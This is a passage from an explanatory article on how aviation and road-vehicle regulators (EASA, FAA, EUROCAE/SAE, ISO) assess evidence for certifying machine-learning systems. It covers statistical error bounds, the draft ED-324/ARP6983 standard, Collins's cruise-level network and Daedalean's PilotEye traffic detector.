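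A better reply is that critics can challenge a written number. A critic who would accept only 80% can use the formula to find that the cars need 144 million miles instead of 69 million. Conventional certification also relies on judgement, but that judgement is harder to vary. For example, the committee behind DO-178C deemed statement coverage satisfactory for level C without giving a figure that a critic could change.

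Another defence is to record possible doubts in the argument and answer each one, as the Assurance 2.0 method requires. This works only for doubts that somebody has thought of. The shuttle's developer might answer twenty recorded doubts without considering wheelchair users. Dong, Huang and colleagues recommend updating the argument as data arrive from use, which may reveal such omissions, but only after the authority has approved the system.

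An authority can still check how much the safety claim depends on each judgement by replacing that judgement with one a critic would accept. For the shuttle, replacing the assumption that failures are independent with the assumption that some pedestrians are hard to detect raises the estimated failure rate about 25-fold, to well above the claimed limit. The developer would then need evidence that the laser scanner detects the people the camera misses, which more tests of the network alone would not provide.

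## What evidence do aviation and other regulators accept?

As of December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has finished general rules for certifying machine learning. EASA has published detailed objectives and is turning them into regulations, while the FAA agrees on evidence with each applicant. A joint standard that both might accept is still a draft. Both authorities are starting with functions whose failure would do limited harm.

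### EASA's objectives and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works alongside a person and may act under human oversight, and a Level 3 system runs with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from design assurance levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause.

EASA's March 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2 but is not binding by itself. EASA can make such guidance binding in a particular project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that existing rules do not cover. It issued one for small aeroplanes after receiving a proposal to build a neural network into an aircraft system. That condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in an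 earlier version of the guidance, which covered only Level 1.

Permanent rules are further off. On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the European Union's AI Act by publishing a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes both supervised learning, where training examples are labelled with correct answers, and unsupervised learning, where they are not. Public comments closed in March 2026, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

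EASA released a proposed Issue 3 of its guidance on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems and two more techniques (EASA, 2026). These are symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic, and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trained Boeing's collision-avoidance network.

### Which objectives ask for proof, tests or statistics

The learning-assurance objectives cover most of what EASA asks for concerning the network itself. The table follows Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, which is based on the guidance in force in 2025.

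| What the applicant must show | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| The data meet stated requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels | Checks of the data |
| The network meets its performance targets on independent data that reflect operating conditions | Testing and statistics |
| The network's performance will carry over to new inputs, within a stated margin | Statistics, sometimes with theoretical analysis |
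| The network tolerates noise, small changes and adverse conditions | Testing, or proof where feasible |
| Conversion for the aircraft computer has not degraded the network | Documentation and comparison tests |
| The training tools are dependable, if the applicant relies on them as evidence | Qualification of the tools |

None of these objectives requires a mathematical proof about the network's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods among the techniques that EASA and others are exploring as acceptable ways to comply. A robustness proof could therefore strengthen an application for certification, but it would not replace the tests on independent data.

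The objective on new inputs, LM-04, asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds". Such a bound limits how much worse a network can do in use than on the data the developer has. Suppose the developer tests one finished network on $n$ new inputs drawn independently from its operational profile. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error rate in use} \;\le\; \text{error rate on the tests} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

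With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. The formula works for any measured error rate, but it is much looser than the 3/n bound when the tests reveal no errors.

A bound based on the training data is harder to obtain, because training chose the network to fit those data. If training could have produced any of $M$ networks, the margin grows to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

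Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each parameter takes 32 bits, $M$ is $2^{416{,}000}$, and a million training examples give a margin of 38 percentage points. With 10,000 examples the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound is uninformative. More refined measures of a network's complexity can give smaller margins, but a reserved test set is simpler. Both formulas also assume that the data follow the operational profile, so a developer could not use either one to detect that an airport has more fog than the test images.

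EASA has looked for practical ways to meet these objectives through MLEAP, a two-year research project that studied methods for data completeness, generalisation and robustness. EASA lists the partners as Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis.

EASA also expects developers to explain how a network reaches its outputs, for example with maps highlighting the parts of an image that influenced an answer. It accepts that developers may not be able to fully explain the network's logic, but then expects extra safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

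EASA will "initially accept only applications" whose machine-learning parts contain no items at level A or B, the most critical levels (quoted in Bezzecchi et al.). An applicant cannot avoid this limit by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system. EASA mentioned no change to the exclusion when it announced Issue 3.

### The FAA's six characteristics

The FAA has not written an equivalent list of objectives. Under its 2024 roadmap, applicants use the existing rules where they work and settle anything new with the FAA in an issue paper. At the industry panel Evans describes, Jon Damush, head of the drone-equipment company uAvionix, said the regulations already allow for this. They repeatedly let applicants show compliance "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", meaning the head of the FAA.

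The FAA roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will cover only learned AI. The FAA wants to begin with advisory functions at assurance levels such as D, and to gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each one and show that the installed system meets them. The last column of the table lists methods that could supply the evidence.

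| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Comparison with labels or an older algorithm |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the operational design domain | Tests or proofs inside it, and a monitor that detects inputs outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error on predictions | Random samples from the operational profile |
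| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A confidence limit on the measured error |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Tests of nearby inputs, a robustness proof or a slope limit |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | A coverage score for operating conditions |

Statistical methods can supply most of this evidence. Formal proof is most useful for sensitivity, where a verifier can check every small change to an input. Neuron coverage is not on the list, which is consistent with the weak evidence that it predicts safety.

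The FAA defines a model's output as "intended" if the input lies inside the operational design domain and "unintended" if it lies outside. Boeing's network failed to turn away from an incoming aircraft at the minimum distance, in the kind of encounter it was built to handle. Cofer calls this failure unintended behaviour, but under the FAA's definition it would be an error in intended behaviour. An applicant who looked for unintended behaviour only outside the domain would miss the failure. Measuring expected error could reveal it, but only if the samples included enough close encounters.

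### The cruise-level network

The clearest example of what the FAA has accepted is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, in which a small level D network replaces a slower algorithm. Collins described its evidence in a white paper, including the tools and settings its engineers used to train the network. The issue paper that records the agreed means of compliance applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for specific types of aircraft equipment.

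Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one component of the software. But level D is relatively undemanding. It requires neither tests against low-level requirements nor structural coverage, the parts of DO-178C that suit a network least. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examined the limited set of objectives that do apply and found that machine learning can meet them, despite major differences from ordinary software development.

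The older algorithm also makes evidence unusually easy to produce. If it takes one second to calculate an altitude, comparing the network with it on three million random inputs would take about 35 days on one computer. If no difference were unacceptable, engineers could be 95% confident that the network differs unacceptably on at most 1 input in a million under the conditions sampled. If the data lacked some combination of aircraft weight and wind, they could calculate the right answers for it without a test flight.

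Collins's agreement is therefore a useful precedent for other networks that imitate an existing program, such as those that compress collision-avoidance tables. A developer of a camera system could use the same format for its evidence, but people would have to label the images, and nobody could calculate the right answers for conditions the images don't cover.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

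Applicants would not have to negotiate every case if both authorities accepted a common standard. EUROCAE and SAE International have been preparing one since 2019, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The seventh draft, described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only networks trained by supervised learning and then frozen. Developers can use it only if a hazard assessment gives a level no higher than C for aircraft, or no higher than the corresponding levels for air traffic equipment.

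The draft treats a trained model, together with the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs, as one unit called a machine-learning constituent. Development follows two linked sequences of steps:

1. Engineers write requirements for the constituent, collect and check the data, train the model, and verify that it meets the requirements.
2. They build the model into aircraft software or hardware under DO-178C or DO-254, then check in the wider system that its performance has survived the conversion.

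The drafting committee treats an installed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". It also says that safety in machine learning depends on performance at set thresholds and accepted errors. These statements are compatible if the requirement allows errors. A network that must be right on 99% of inputs is "correct" at 99.2%, although it gives a wrong answer on 1 input in 125. The conventional safety assessment must then show that the aircraft can tolerate those wrong answers.

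The standard is late. SAE members voted on a draft in April 2025 and sent about 1,800 comments. The committee planned another vote for March 2026 and publication in June. That June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development in its annual report. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

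Even if the standard is published, each authority will still have to decide whether to recognise it. EASA's main worry is that it will arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA has the more basic objection that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers make a network and too little on evaluating the finished one.

There is a good case for the FAA's view. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs of the same documented process can produce networks that behave differently on some inputs. The records for both would be almost identical even if one network were worse. Since nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements, evidence about the process supports weaker conclusions about the product than it does for conventional software.

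But the meaning of a finished network's test results also depends on how the network was developed. For example, an authority could learn only from the developers' records that they had tried 20 networks on the same test set and submitted the best one. The records also show where the images came from and who labelled them. An authority needs both test results and development records, and the draft does include verification of the trained model. The FAA's six characteristics could supply the measurable requirements for that step.

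### An AI traffic detector still awaiting approval

The best-known candidate for level C approval is a system from the Swiss company Daedalean that looks for other aircraft in camera images. It can warn a pilot about gliders, drones and other traffic that does not broadcast its position. The aeroplane version, PilotEye, is a joint project with the avionics maker Avidyne. Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for permission to install it on existing aircraft, with EASA reviewing it at the same time, according to the company's account in Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*.

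PilotEye's expected approval date has slipped. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* reported that approval should come by the end of the year and that the authorities had completed two of four audits. In a conventional software project, the four audits cover planning, development, verification and final compliance, in that order. If Daedalean's audits followed the same order, the authorities had not yet reviewed its verification results by June. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA still described PilotEye as undergoing certification.

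No approval appears to be public as of December 2026. The defence company Destinus bought Daedalean in January, and its announcement (Destinus, 2026) calls Daedalean's technology "certified" but names no certificate. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed its recent guidance, research and proposed rules but mentioned no approved product. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had expected a system that warns of runway overruns to be certified first, followed by traffic detection.

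The public evidence for the traffic detector includes a description of the helicopter version by Sourcehere, which mentions more than 1,200 hours of flight tests and extensive simulation. Even if the system had made no serious errors in those hours, the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious errors would be one per 400 hours. Hours are also a poor unit, because a detector can miss an aircraft only when one is nearby, and most flying hours contain few close encounters.

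Real encounters are expensive to stage. Damush told the panel that another company, Iris Automation, flew more than 17,000 to train its own detector. Even if a developer reserved that many for testing and the detector missed none, the tests would show only that it misses at most about 1 in 5,700. Simulation can supply more encounters, provided that simulated aircraft look enough like real ones to the network.

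*CoDANN II*, a research report by EASA and Daedalean, examines other safeguards for this use, including an in-flight monitor that detects images unlike the training data. Such a monitor could help in unfamiliar conditions, but it would probably not flag an ordinary-looking image in which the network missed a distant glider. Pilots still have to look out of the window, and PilotEye is meant to back up existing traffic equipment.

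### Limiting criticality instead of supplying more evidence

Applicants have less to prove if their system is restricted to less critical functions. For equipment failures on large aircraft, authorities normally expect major effects no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous effects no more than once in 10 million, and catastrophic effects no more than once in a billion. They do not apply these figures to software errors, but the figures indicate how much confidence each level requires. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating these rates by testing alone would take 300,000, 30 million and 3 billion failure-free hours, respectively.

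A large test programme with simulation might reach 300,000 hours. For the higher levels, conventional developers rely on written requirements, traceable code and structural coverage instead of test hours, but a trained network has no equivalent for these. So neither test hours nor the conventional methods are enough yet to certify a network at level A or B. The limit at level C restricts networks to uses where testing can still provide much of the evidence. The drafting committee says the limit guards against "novelty uncertainties".

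Research on the higher levels continues. The runway-alignment study by Paul and colleagues presents an argument for a level A system but does not establish the network's failure probability. Another FAA report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still finds it uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

The limit works only if the function is classified correctly. Engineers may rate an advisory function as level C or D partly because they expect the pilot to catch its mistakes. If pilots come to trust a traffic detector and look outside less often, missing a glider becomes more dangerous than the engineers assumed. EASA warns in its conference paper that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An applicant therefore needs evidence about pilots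 as well as the network, for example from simulator trials in which the detector fails to report an approaching aircraft.

The FAA hopes to move to more critical functions as experience grows. A thousand aircraft that each fly 500 hours a year would log 300,000 hours, enough to support a modest claim, in about seven months, but would need 60 years to log 30 million. A good record for one advisory network is also weak evidence for a different network that lands the aircraft. Service experience may show authorities which kinds of evidence predict good performance, but accumulated hours alone cannot justify level B or A.

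### Road vehicles

Road-vehicle standards set no comparable limit on machine learning. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, but here D is the strictest. For conventional software, it highly recommends branch coverage from grade B upwards and MC/DC at grade D. It recommends formal verification at grades C and D, so developers can use other methods if they justify the choice. It sets numerical failure targets for random hardware faults but does not require developers to estimate software failure rates by random sampling.

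ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify and check the data, test the trained model, and combine the results in an assurance argument. The document does not require the same coverage score, number of samples or type of proof for every system. It builds on ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality. Under that standard, developers look for dangerous situations that nobody anticipated and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Sampling from real driving and simulation is important for showing this.

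| | ISO 26262 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Structural coverage of code, stricter at higher grades | Coverage of the data and operating conditions, with measures the developer justifies |
| Sampling | No estimate of software failure rates | Tests on representative data, with targets the developer justifies |
| Formal methods | Recommended at the two highest grades | One option among several |

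This flexibility lets a developer use a network to detect pedestrians, where a single miss could kill someone. European authorities approve each vehicle type before sale, but American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Some states, including California, require a permit before a company can run cars without drivers. Elsewhere in the United States, a car may be on the road before anyone but its manufacturer has judged whether the evidence is strong enough.
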